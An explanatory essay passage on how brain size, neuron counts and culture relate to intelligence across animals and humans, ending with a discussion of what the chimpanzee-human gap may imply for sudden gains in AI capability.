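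The brainstem and the other structures outside the cortex and cerebellum carry signals to and from the body, so they are a better guide to how much brain is needed to run it. The elephant has about 0.7 billion neurons there, the same as a human, in four times the mass of tissue. The minke whale has 88 million, perhaps because it has no limbs. Evidently, a body a hundred times heavier than a person's doesn't need more of these neurons. This is evidence against the assumption behind EQ that each extra tonne of body requires a fixed amount of extra brain.

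Paul Manger, an anatomist who worked on both the elephant and the whale studies, suggests that whale brains grew large partly to keep themselves warm. Water draws heat from a body about 90 times faster than air at the same temperature, and whale brains expanded when the oceans cooled some 32 million years ago. Manger's group found proteins that let cells release energy as heat in all of the minke whale's cortical neurons and a large share of its glia. In hoofed mammals on land, about 35% of cortical neurons have these proteins. Other specialists, among them Lori Marino, reject the theory and attribute the growth to the demands of social life. The proteins show that whale brains could produce extra heat, but not that they grew large for that purpose. Cell counts also give no sign that whales added glia for warmth. The minke's cortex has 42 non-neuronal cells for every neuron, the highest ratio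 yet found with the isotropic fractionator, but the general mammalian rule predicts that ratio for neurons so thinly spread.

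## How well does brain size predict ability?

Researchers need test scores to know how well a person or animal solves problems, because cell counts only measure what a brain contains. Biologists have given many species the same tests, psychologists have compared people's brain scans with their scores on intelligence tests, and archaeologists can compare the tools of extinct humans with the size of their braincases.

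### Tests across species

Laboratories test different sets of animals in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Robert Deaner, a psychologist at Grand Valley State University in Michigan, tried to get round this by reusing old results. According to Discover's *What are the smartest primates*, he went through hundreds of studies and sorted them into nine kinds of task, such as finding a way through a maze or working out which of several tangled strings leads to food. In *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, Deaner and colleagues (2006) compared primates only with others that had faced a similar procedure. Using a statistical model, they found that the same groups generally came out ahead across tasks. Very few of the 24 genera (groups of closely related species) did well at one task and particularly badly at another. Great apes clustered at the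 top and lemurs at the bottom.

The next year Deaner's group compared these rankings with eight measures of brain size. The university's announcement, *Bigger is smarter* (2007), reports that whole-brain size predicted the rankings well and neocortex size did no better. The measures that corrected for body size did not predict the rankings, which counts against the encephalization quotient (EQ) as a predictor of ability. Deaner still thought that large animals probably use some of their extra brain to run their bodies, since otherwise elephants and whales should be smarter than people.

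A later study by van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (2024), also found that primates' scores rose with total brain size and that EQ did not predict them. The relationship grew stronger as they removed species with only a few tested animals, which would be expected if small samples had been obscuring a real pattern. The size of the brain regions thought to handle short-term memory predicted scores no better than total brain size.

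The evidence is less clear outside the primates. In 2014, Evan MacLean and many collaborators tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks that require an animal to hold back an obvious but wrong action. In the A-not-B task, the animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches the experimenter move it, and makes an error if it searches the old place. In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and an animal that reaches straight for the food bumps into the wall. Brain volume predicted success better than anything else the researchers tried, and the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly.

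*Self-control has a social role in primates*, a reanalysis of these data, argues that monkeys and apes account for the whole effect. On the A-not-B task, the link with brain size was significant in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not in the other species (p = 0.71). Only monkeys and apes did better than chance. But the other species were just six lemurs and lemur relatives, three birds and one rodent, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. MacLean's group did report a link in non-primates on the cylinder task.

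For *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores* (2016), Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a latched box with food inside. About a third of the animals opened it. Bears did best, while no mongoose or meerkat succeeded. Relative brain size was the useful predictor, although that kind of measure had failed in Deaner's primates. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports that songbird species with larger brains solved more problems in captivity, whether or not the researchers corrected for body size.

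Some of this disagreement comes from the data. According to *Whatever you want*, a critical study of the field, body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size between primates. Comparisons of absolute and relative brain size therefore depend on the remaining tenth, where a few odd species or a poor estimate of body mass can change which measure predicts ability better. Another problem is that the species are related. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and do well in tests, but they inherited much of their brain size and ability from a common ancestor, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Modern analyses allow for this, which leaves them with less evidence than the number of species suggests.

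### Is the test fair?

All these studies assume that a low score means low ability. In *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) names the two persistent problems in this research as how to measure the brain and how to measure ability across species. A test that uses a latched box favours animals that have strong paws and are inclined to investigate boxes. Colour vision, patience, hunger and fear of new objects can also affect a score.

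The cylinder task shows how hard it is to separate these influences from ability. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that three species in the crow family did as well on it as great apes. A raven's brain weighs about a thirtieth as much as a chimpanzee's, and its pallium has about a fifth as many neurons as a chimpanzee's cortex. But both animals make almost no mistakes on the task, so it can't show whether one would do better than the other on a harder test.

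Parrots, which also have many neurons, did much worse than the crows and ravens. Yet parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, which seems to take more self-control. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* leaves open whether parrots are bad at checking a movement or the cylinder task is a poor test of it. The parrots improved quickly with practice, so inexperience with transparent barriers may have lowered their scores. *The comparative science of “self-control”* raises the broader objection that inhibiting a reach is only one part of what people mean by self-control, and that the two tasks reveal little about how the rest of it evolved.

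The choice of tasks can change how species rank. When researchers gave lemurs a set of problems already used with monkeys and apes, the lemurs did worse on problems about objects but matched the monkeys and apes on problems about other individuals. Some fish with tiny brains perform as well as primates on various tests. This may be because the tests are too easy to show what a large brain is for, rather than because brain size doesn't matter.

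### Do neuron counts predict better?

If brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons, counting neurons should give better predictions. The most direct support comes from wild birds. Biologists compared neuron counts for 99 species with a database of more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques. Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, even after accounting for body mass. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which has less to do with thinking, was a weaker predictor. Because neuron density falls as bird brains grow, the species with the densest brains were not the most innovative. The number of neurons therefore appears to matter more than how tightly they are packed.

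In 2023 Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys, and inferred that it might have had comparable abilities. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) reply that the relationship between neuron counts and ability in living animals is too noisy for such an inference. They accept that neurons matter, as one factor among many, but judge the evidence for an outstanding contribution from raw neuron counts to be ambiguous even in primates, the most tested group. They know of only one study that links cognition to neuron numbers that researchers actually counted and also accounts for the relatedness of species.

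Part of their case is that neuron counts have the same weakness as brain mass, because they too rise with body size. Body mass explains 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals and around 90% among primates. The figure is 60% across all birds and 88% among parrots and songbirds. Humans and ravens have about as many neurons as expected for animals of their size in their groups. These close correlations suggest that bodies make demands on the forebrain. Southern elephant seals show an extreme difference within a species. Males are far bigger than females and their brains average 1,431 grams, compared with 899 for females, but nobody has suggested that males are correspondingly more intelligent.

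Caspar and colleagues also withdrew their argument that whales have more cortical neurons than people but no greater ability, after the new count of neurons in the minke whale's brain. This removes a counterexample to the neuron theory but adds no positive evidence for it, because nobody has tested how well minke whales solve problems.

Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, raise the possibility that the link between brain size and cognition is spurious. Brains also regulate the body, process sensory information and plan movements, and an animal with a larger brain may be better at all of these. In their model of primates, brain size was most closely associated with body size. Its associations with sensory abilities, motor abilities and cognition were slightly weaker, and about equal to one another. Primates with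 larger brains do tend to have better cognition, but they also tend to have better eyesight and use of their hands, and we can't tell from the correlation alone which of these abilities the extra tissue evolved to serve.

### Brain volume and test scores in people

People are much easier to compare fairly with one another. They can all take the same test in their own language, and an MRI scanner measures the volume of a living brain to within a few per cent. Researchers usually report the relationship between brain volume and test scores as a correlation, written r, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in a straight line.

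In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. They also found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished, which would make the true correlation lower. In 2022, Pietschnig's group pooled data from over 26,000 people and again found 0.24. This time they ran the analysis with many combinations of reasonable choices, such as which tests to include and how to correct for missing studies. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with most in the mid-0.20s.

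A single large study avoids the problem of unpublished results if the researchers commit to an analysis in advance. Gideon Nave and colleagues did this in 2019 with 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. After controlling for sex, age, height, socioeconomic status and genetic ancestry, they found that brain volume correlated at 0.19 with scores on a reasoning test and at 0.12 with educational attainment. The test is brief and somewhat unreliable, which weakens any correlation with it, so the 0.19 correlation is consistent with the pooled figure.

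The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Brain size therefore accounts for 4% of the variation in test scores if the correlation is 0.2, and just under 6% if it is 0.24. The other 94% to 96% comes from something else, including errors in the tests. IQ scores have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.2, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, which is roughly 10% larger, would be expected to score 0.2 × 15 = 3 points above average. With the same correlation, if two people are picked at random, the one with the larger brain has about a 56% chance of getting the higher score.

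An effect this small could easily have another cause. Good food and little illness in childhood may lead to both larger brains and better scores, without either causing the other. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they share parents, a home and most of their circumstances. In 2019 James Lee and colleagues compared siblings among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study. The sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after they corrected for the unreliability of the tests. The correlation was 0.19 among 2,698 members of Minnesota families, for whom they had head circumference instead of scans. Earlier sibling studies had found no correlation, but each had fewer than 100 people.

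Lee's group also used genetic data to test whether brain size affects ability. If a larger brain raises ability, then genetic variants that enlarge the brain should, on average, also lead to more years of education. Variants that lead to more education need not enlarge the brain, because they could help someone stay in school in other ways. The group found this pattern, which is consistent with brain size having a causal effect. But the method relies on a simplified model of how genes affect both traits, and years of education are a rough proxy for ability. I would put more weight on the sibling comparisons, except that siblings also differ in illnesses and conditions in the womb.

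The relationship also doesn't hold between the sexes. Men's brains are on average about 10% larger than women's, so at 3 IQ points per 10%, men would average about 3 points higher, but *Bigger is smarter* notes that there is no consistent difference in IQ. This may be because the extra volume holds few extra neurons, since Castro-Fonseca and colleagues counted about as many in women's neocortex as in men's.

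### Breeding for larger brains

Breeding experiments in animals can test whether enlarging the brain improves ability. A group in Sweden led by Alexander Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations the brains of the two lines differed by about 9%, and females from the large-brained line were better at telling groups of two symbols from groups of four. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* reports that females from the large-brained lines also have more neurons. Because the breeders chose the fish by brain size alone, this is better evidence of causation than a comparison of wild species, but it isn't conclusive, since genes that enlarge the brain may also change how it works.

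A study of laboratory mice found no link between the number of neurons and performance. It compared ordinary mice and did not breed any for larger brains, so it is closer to the human scans than to the guppy experiment. An effect as weak as the one in humans would be very hard to detect without a very large group of mice. Dogs, like the guppies, do show a link. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a comparison in which larger-brained breeds were better at holding back an action. Caspar and colleagues call the evidence within species equivocal, which seems fair.

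### Extinct humans

The fossil record includes people with brains as large as ours and others with brains about a third the size. Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, had braincases of roughly 1,200 to 1,750 cubic centimetres, and their average was at least equal to the modern 1,350. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* ranks their encephalisation quotients (EQs) among the highest in the genus *Homo*, and notes that they and modern humans evolved such high values separately. Neanderthal braincases are longer and lower than ours, so a similar volume may have contained different proportions of tissue.

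Archaeologists agree that Neanderthals hunted large animals, used fire and made stone tools that required several steps of preparation, but disagree about whether they made art. Paintings in three Spanish caves have been dated to more than 64,000 years ago, before modern humans settled there, which would make Neanderthals the painters, but other specialists dispute the dating. Even if Neanderthals made these paintings, they left far less art and fewer kinds of tools than the modern humans who replaced them. That could be because their brains were different, or because they lived in small, scattered groups with fewer people to learn from.

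*Homo floresiensis*, found on the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres, close to the size of a chimpanzee's. Excavators found simple stone tools in the same cave as its bones, in layers from about 190,000 to 50,000 years old, and most specialists accept that this species made them. The early claim that it also used fire now looks doubtful, because the clearest traces of fire in the cave date from after modern humans arrived. If it did make the tools, a species with a brain this small could strike sharp flakes from a stone, which no wild chimpanzee is known to do on purpose.

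The claims about *Homo naledi* are much more contentious. This South African species had a brain of about 460 to 610 cubic centimetres and lived some 240,000 to 335,000 years ago. Lee Berger's team reported in 2023 that the species buried its dead deep in a cave and engraved the walls, and has also argued that it used fire for light. Critics answered that natural processes could have moved and covered the bodies, which the team had not ruled out, and that nobody had dated the engravings. If Berger is right, a brain less than half the size of ours was enough for behaviour that many researchers had attributed only to large-brained humans. Until the dispute is settled, *Homo floresiensis* and its tools are more reliable evidence.

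### Why a weak effect and a strong one can both be real

Within our own species, brain volume accounts for about 4% to 6% of the variation in test scores. Across species, the percentage depends heavily on which ones are included. The relationship is strong in a sample of lemurs, monkeys and apes, but weakens when ravens and elephants are added. Three or four extinct human species are too few to calculate a percentage.

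The weak relationship among people is compatible with a strong one among primates. People's brains are all nearly the same size, so size can explain little of the variation in their scores. Suppose that a 10% larger brain brings the same benefit between species as between people, and that all other factors add the same amount of variation in both cases. Among people, size contributes 4 parts of the variation and other factors 96. In a group of species whose brain sizes are spread ten times as widely on a proportional scale, size would contribute 400 parts against the same 96, because variation grows with the square of the spread. That spread is plausible for primates, whose brains range from about 2 grams in a mouse lemur to about 500 in a gorilla. Size would then account for 400 ÷ 496, or 81%, of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9.

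The real share is probably lower, since species also differ in their hands, senses and diets, which adds scatter. The calculation shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that the benefit per 10% is the same at both levels, and a comparison with chimpanzees suggests that it isn't. A human brain is about 3.25 times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, which is a little over twelve successive increases of 10%. At 3 points each, the gap would be about 37 IQ points. IQ has no real meaning for an ape, but a person who scores 37 points below average can usually hold a conversation, and many such people learn to read. No chimpanzee has come close to doing either, so the gap between the species is much larger than the effect of brain volume among people would predict.

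## How much of the human advantage comes from culture?

The two species differ even more in what they have done to the world. A human brain is only three to four times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, but humans number more than eight billion, farm much of the land and have visited the Moon. Chimpanzees live in scattered African forests and use sticks and stones as tools.

Brain size can't account for all of the human advantage, because much of it arose too recently. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000. Brains did not grow in that time, so the differences between an engineer and an Ice Age hunter come mostly from culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and customs that people learn from one another. It is less clear how much culture contributed to the first humans' advantage over other apes, and whether culture required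 a larger brain to begin.

### Children against apes

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the main thing people inherit that apes lack is a talent for learning from others. Small children are unusually good at copying, communicating and working out what someone else wants, and they use these skills to absorb what their group already knows. Most other adult abilities follow from this learning. The rival "general intelligence" hypothesis is that a larger brain does everything better, including remembering, learning and reasoning.

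The two ideas predict different results for children too young for school. If a larger brain improves everything, these children should beat apes at every kind of problem. If the human talent is social, they should beat apes at problems about other people but do about as well as apes at problems about objects.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes were 3 to 21 years old and lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. Everyone did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward hidden under a cup while the experimenter moved the cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, or telling from a rattle which cup held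 the food. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube, using a pointing finger as a clue, or telling from a failed attempt what the experimenter had been trying to do.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
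| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. By that age a child's brain is already more than twice as heavy as an adult chimpanzee's, but the children did not yet do better on problems about objects. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no general factor, meaning that individuals who did well on one task did not tend to do well on all of them. They conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not simply a matter of "more cerebral horsepower".

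The tie on the physical tasks looks less exact when each task is considered separately. Given one try each, only 23% of the children used a stick to reach a reward, compared with 74% of the chimpanzees. On the other three tasks about causes, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Without the stick task, the children would lead on the physical tasks by about five points. The social average depends just as heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the score. Without that task, the children's social lead falls from 38 points to 20, which is still much larger than their physical lead would be without the stick task.

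Lucky guesses also hide some of the difference. An animal choosing between two cups is right half the time by chance, and 90% of the physical tasks allowed such lucky guesses, compared with a third of the social ones. On the rattling cups, the chimpanzees scored 61% and the children 85%, which is 11 and 35 points above chance. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the children were better at judging causes, and suggest that the human speciality may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

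### Objections and later tests

Researchers have since given all or part of this test battery to ten other primate species and four species of parrot, according to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The results for monkeys are a reason not to read much into the tie. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five baboons and found that they largely matched the apes. None of the monkeys used the stick, but they did as well as the apes on the other tasks about causes. The macaques beat both ape species at reading gaze and intentions, mainly because they kept looking where the experimenter looked, which could be a simple reflex.

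A baboon's brain weighs about a third as much as a chimpanzee's. Schmitt and colleagues take their results as a challenge to any simple link between brain size and ability, but they also consider that the social tasks may be too hard, and the physical ones too easy, to separate monkeys from apes. The second explanation seems more likely, since great apes did best when Deaner's group pooled the results of older experiments. If the tests can't separate baboons from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and children doesn't prove that both understand objects equally well.

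The social half has drawn more criticism. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) list nine studies that compared apes directly with children, including this one, and argue that the groups differed in much more than species. The apes were mostly older and were tested through a barrier in an enclosure, while the children sat in a laboratory with a parent. Most importantly, unlike the apes, the children had spent their lives among people who point at things. Two of the apes in an earlier pointing experiment had grown up in human surroundings, and when Leavens compared only those two with the children, they did about as well.

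Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their apes had close contact with human carers, and the bolder apes did no better on the social tasks than the shy ones, which counts against nervousness as the explanation. The apes also matched the children on the physical tasks, which suggests they weren't under some general handicap. But a lack of practice with human gestures would lower only the social scores, so the objection still holds for the tasks that involve pointing. It is less convincing for the largest difference, in learning by watching, where the apes had to copy an action. If Leavens and colleagues are right, the gap in inherited social talent is smaller than it looks, and more of the human advantage comes from upbringing and therefore from culture.

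Wobber and colleagues (2014) gave 14 tasks to young children, chimpanzees and bonobos of similar ages. At two, the children were ahead only on social tasks. By four they were ahead on the physical tasks too, while the apes had barely improved. The cultural hypothesis predicts this pattern, because the children had spent two more years learning from other people. We would also expect it if a larger brain takes longer to mature and then does everything better.

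Some social skills depend on where a child grows up. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality theory*, a review critical of Tomasello's work, notes that the age at which children pass the standard spoken tests of whether they know that someone else can be mistaken varies between cultures. Children from different cultures do about equally well on tests without words.

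### How knowledge accumulates

Chimpanzees learn some habits from each other, but people build on what they learn. Cumulative culture is knowledge that improves as it passes down the generations, so no one has to invent all of it alone. The hunters of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, with seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. A small error at any step could ruin the arrow. It is hard to imagine one person working all that out from nothing.

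*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how such skills improve or disappear. In the model, N learners all try to copy the best arrow-maker of the previous generation. Most end up worse than this teacher, with the typical learner falling short by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Learners also vary, by an amount β, because they misunderstand different things or try different experiments. A few get lucky and surpass the teacher, and the next generation copies the best of these.

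With more learners, the best one is likely to be better. Under the distribution of errors that Henrich assumes, the best of N learners exceeds the typical learner by an average of β × (0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The change in skill from one generation to the next is therefore

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. It holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577), so only a larger population makes progress. If α is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. A group of 4,000 would get better at the skill each generation, while a group of 800 would gradually lose it, even though no one had become less intelligent. For an easier skill, with α five times β, the threshold is about 80 learners, so both groups would improve.

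Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 about 3,000 years later. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, which are presumably easier to copy, became slightly finer. Henrich puts the number of adults learning any one craft at roughly 800, based on an estimated population of 4,000.

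Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave things up because they no longer needed them. Seals and seabirds may have been a better source of food than fish, for example, and grease may have kept out the cold better than clothing. Henrich answers that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder climate and kept their nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. They also had at least twice the population and regular contact with larger groups to the north. The Tasmanians may never have fished much, since the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that never having developed fishing would be just as puzzling as having lost it.

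Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its use in Tasmania, mainly because people in few societies learn as the model requires. In many small societies, children learn crafts mostly from their parents. The simulations show no link between population size and skill if everyone learns only from a parent or copies whatever is most common. Henrich had calculated that some learning from parents slows the change without moving the threshold, but this still requires people to copy the best maker the rest of the time. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group whose skills are declining can practise more, trade or accept a smaller catch. They also find that the archaeological evidence does not support the theory. Supporters of the model replied that the critique had left out studies linking larger populations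 to faster innovation.

The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence for a precise effect of population size. The model is more useful for showing that a group's skills can rise or fall while its members' brains stay the same, provided that learners can identify and copy someone skilled.

### Culture needs capable brains

The obvious reply to the cultural hypothesis is that culture itself depends on large brains, since it takes a lot of brainpower to copy a 14-step procedure, remember it and notice when a mistake has improved it. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) tried to show how brain size and culture could each have driven the growth of the other.

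Their simulation follows 50 groups of animals for 200,000 generations. Each animal inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others, and it can't hold more knowledge than its brain has room for. A larger brain makes an animal more likely to die before reproducing, while useful knowledge makes it less likely to. An animal with an empty brain has a 25% chance of dying this way if the brain's size is 50, and always does if the size is 100. Filling the size-50 brain with knowledge lowers the risk to about 9% at a middling setting for how much knowledge helps.

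Most simulated species continued to learn mainly on their own, but a feedback loop formed under a narrow range of conditions. Larger brains first evolved because they made individuals better at working things out alone. As the resulting knowledge accumulated, copying it became more useful than rediscovering it. Knowledge allowed groups to grow, and larger groups had more knowledge to copy, which favored still larger brains to store it. The loop required accurate copying and was less likely where a few individuals had most of the offspring. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found a similar runaway process in a separate simulation, most often when some traditions helped the individual and others helped the group.

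These models show that the loop could have happened. Muthukrishna and colleagues also compare their model with real animals. In their simulations, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72 among species that rely on social learning and 0.42 among those that mostly learn alone. The measured correlation for primates is about 0.5 to 0.6. This is weak support for the model at best, because rival theories of brain evolution also predict that primates with larger brains live in larger groups.

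The models don't explain why the loop started in our ancestors and not in the ancestors of chimpanzees. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* argues that the benefits people get from cooperation today can't be the reason it evolved, since natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits. One possible explanation, which Moore (2025) describes in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, is that human infants are alert long before they can move around, so they spend their first year watching their caregivers. Young chimpanzees can soon explore on their own, and they become more solitary learners.

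If brains and culture grew together, we can't sensibly assign each a percentage of the human advantage, just as we can't say how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width. Apes that grow up with people get better at following a pointing finger, but none has learned arithmetic or held a real conversation, so culture does little without a human brain. A human brain without culture is harder to study. The few children known to have grown up in isolation did badly, but they had also suffered terrible neglect.

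Culture has changed enormously over the last 12,000 years while brain size has not, so larger brains explain almost none of the growth in human power during that time. Over the previous two or three million years, brains and culture both grew, and nobody has managed to separate their effects.

### What the gap implies for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, uses the same gap to argue that AI could improve suddenly. Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same parts and layout, and differ only modestly in size by the standards of computing, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that small changes to a mind can produce very large gains in ability. If so, a fairly ordinary improvement might take an AI system from less capable than people to far more capable, with little warning.

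Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, gave a less mysterious version in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described humans as a scaled-up primate with a longer childhood in which to learn. AI developers make similar changes when they give networks more parameters and train them on more data. If a childhood twice as long provides twice the experience, a brain 3.25 times as large does roughly 6.5 times as much computing while it learns. An AI company can increase its training computation by that factor in a year or two. On this account, the human example suggests that scale alone can produce large gains in ability. Shulman also gives culture a role, since a large brain and a long childhood are more worthwhile when there is language and technology to learn.

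The problem with both arguments is that they rest on one case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy, opens by observing that cleverer animals don't generally dominate less clever ones. Leopards kill chimpanzees, for example, though chimpanzees are surely more intelligent. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not. The opening poster thinks there could be another threshold between people and a more advanced AI, but sees no reason to be 90% confident of it.

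Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has debated the subject with Yudkowsky, thinks the jump came from a change in what evolution was selecting for. Chimpanzees' survival depends little on inventing technology or passing on knowledge, so evolution had left easy improvements in those abilities unused. Once such improvements began to aid survival, our ancestors gained them quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start and test for usefulness continually, so they should find the easy improvements as they go. Progress could still be fast, but it would be less likely to come in one jump.

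This argument weakens if developers can't measure everything that matters. They train systems on the tasks available, and important abilities may appear as a side effect. Something similar happened in human evolution. Natural selection never favoured people for proving theorems, yet brains that evolved for finding food and getting along with neighbours can prove them. Yudkowsky often makes this point, and Christiano's account doesn't rule it out.

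The cultural explanation gives another reason to doubt that the jump will be repeated. Language models train on a huge body of human writing, so they have had from the start the accumulated knowledge that apes lacked. One participant in the online discussion doubts that a language model built in 1950, with modern computing power but no internet to learn from, could have done much. If human power came from gaining access to accumulated knowledge, AI already has that access and can't gain it a second time.

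However, access to knowledge is different from the ability to use it. Sanctuary chimpanzees live among people for years and learn very little of what those people know. Similarly, a large network may learn things that a small one misses when both train on the same text. AI systems can also add to the supply of knowledge.

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, goes further and rejects the analogy altogether, because language and cumulative technology took humans from having none to having some. Humans have a physics that predicts the movements of the planets, and chimpanzees have no physics. A more capable mind could refine those predictions, but it could not repeat the step from no science to some science. Vinding also argues that such a mind would be less baffling to us than we are to chimpanzees, since we could at least describe its physical limits and the incentives it faced.

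The last point seems right, but the rest of the argument proves less than it appears to. By Vinding's own account, the leap took place between early humans and modern ones, over thousands of years. Ice Age hunters had already taken the step from zero to one, since they had language and passed on complicated crafts. The difference between them and an industrial society is one of quantity, built up by the same kind of brain. If a difference of quantity can separate a spear from a nuclear missile, a mind that offers only more of the same could still be overwhelmingly more powerful.

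Vinding also uses chess to argue that people are closer to the ceiling than we tend to think. In the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a beginner is rated about 300, and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. Vinding cites an estimate of 3,600 for perfect play, so the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But the best human would still score only about 1.5% of the points against a perfect player. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible move in every position, while nobody knows of a comparable ceiling in science or engineering.

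Several people in the online discussion expect AI to accumulate knowledge far faster than people do. It takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, who then ages and dies. A trained network can be copied in seconds or minutes, and each copy has all the original's skills, including those a person could learn only through a long apprenticeship. One system could also be expert in every field at once, so a result in one field wouldn't go unnoticed in another for years. The original poster agrees that AI could be much better than people at accumulating knowledge, but doubts that being better at it matters as much as being able to do it at all. Another participant thinks speed is the only difference left.

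Henrich's formula suggests that copying networks exactly would prevent any skill from being lost, however difficult it was or however few systems had it, because α would be zero. But β would also be zero, and in the model all improvement comes from differences between learners. A million identical copies that make the same mistakes would preserve their knowledge perfectly but add nothing to it. To make progress, they would have to work on different problems, run experiments and share what they found. Human researchers already do this, but they have to share their results through papers and lectures, which other people have to find time to understand.

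## Why did brains stop growing, and do the same limits apply to machines?

Human knowledge kept accumulating long after human brains stopped growing. Over about 2.5 million years, our ancestors' brains grew from roughly the size of a chimpanzee's to three times that, then levelled off. If they levelled off because no thinking system benefits from being larger than that, building a network far larger than the brain would waste money. If they levelled off because food was scarce or nerve fibres were slow, that has little bearing on machines.

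### Food, birth and childhood

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body spends at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. In a newborn the share is 65%. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) puts the brain's heat output at about 15 watts, which implies roughly 75 watts for the whole resting body. A brain two and a half times as large, running at the same rate, would need about 22 more watts, so a person would need about 30% more food to meet the body's energy needs at rest.

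That would be a heavy burden for people who hunt and gather, but a body could sustain it. Hofman argues that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to deliver more blood, which would also carry away the extra heat. He cites a 1995 analysis by Cochrane and colleagues, which concluded that heat and energy supply alone were unlikely to constrain the brain until it reached at least ten times its present size.

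Larger brains also make birth harder, because a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that also has to work for walking upright. Hofman doubts that this sets the limit either, because more of the brain's growth can happen after birth. But later growth means a longer childhood, during which adults have to feed and protect a child who can't yet reproduce. Hofman estimates that the human lifespan doubled while the brain tripled in size.

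Brains could stop growing even while a species could still meet all of these demands. Natural selection favours a larger brain only while the extra tissue increases the number of surviving offspring overall. Whether it does depends on diet, predators and the danger of childbirth, so a species' brain may stop growing well short of the size at which the species would think best.

### Longer wires and slower signals

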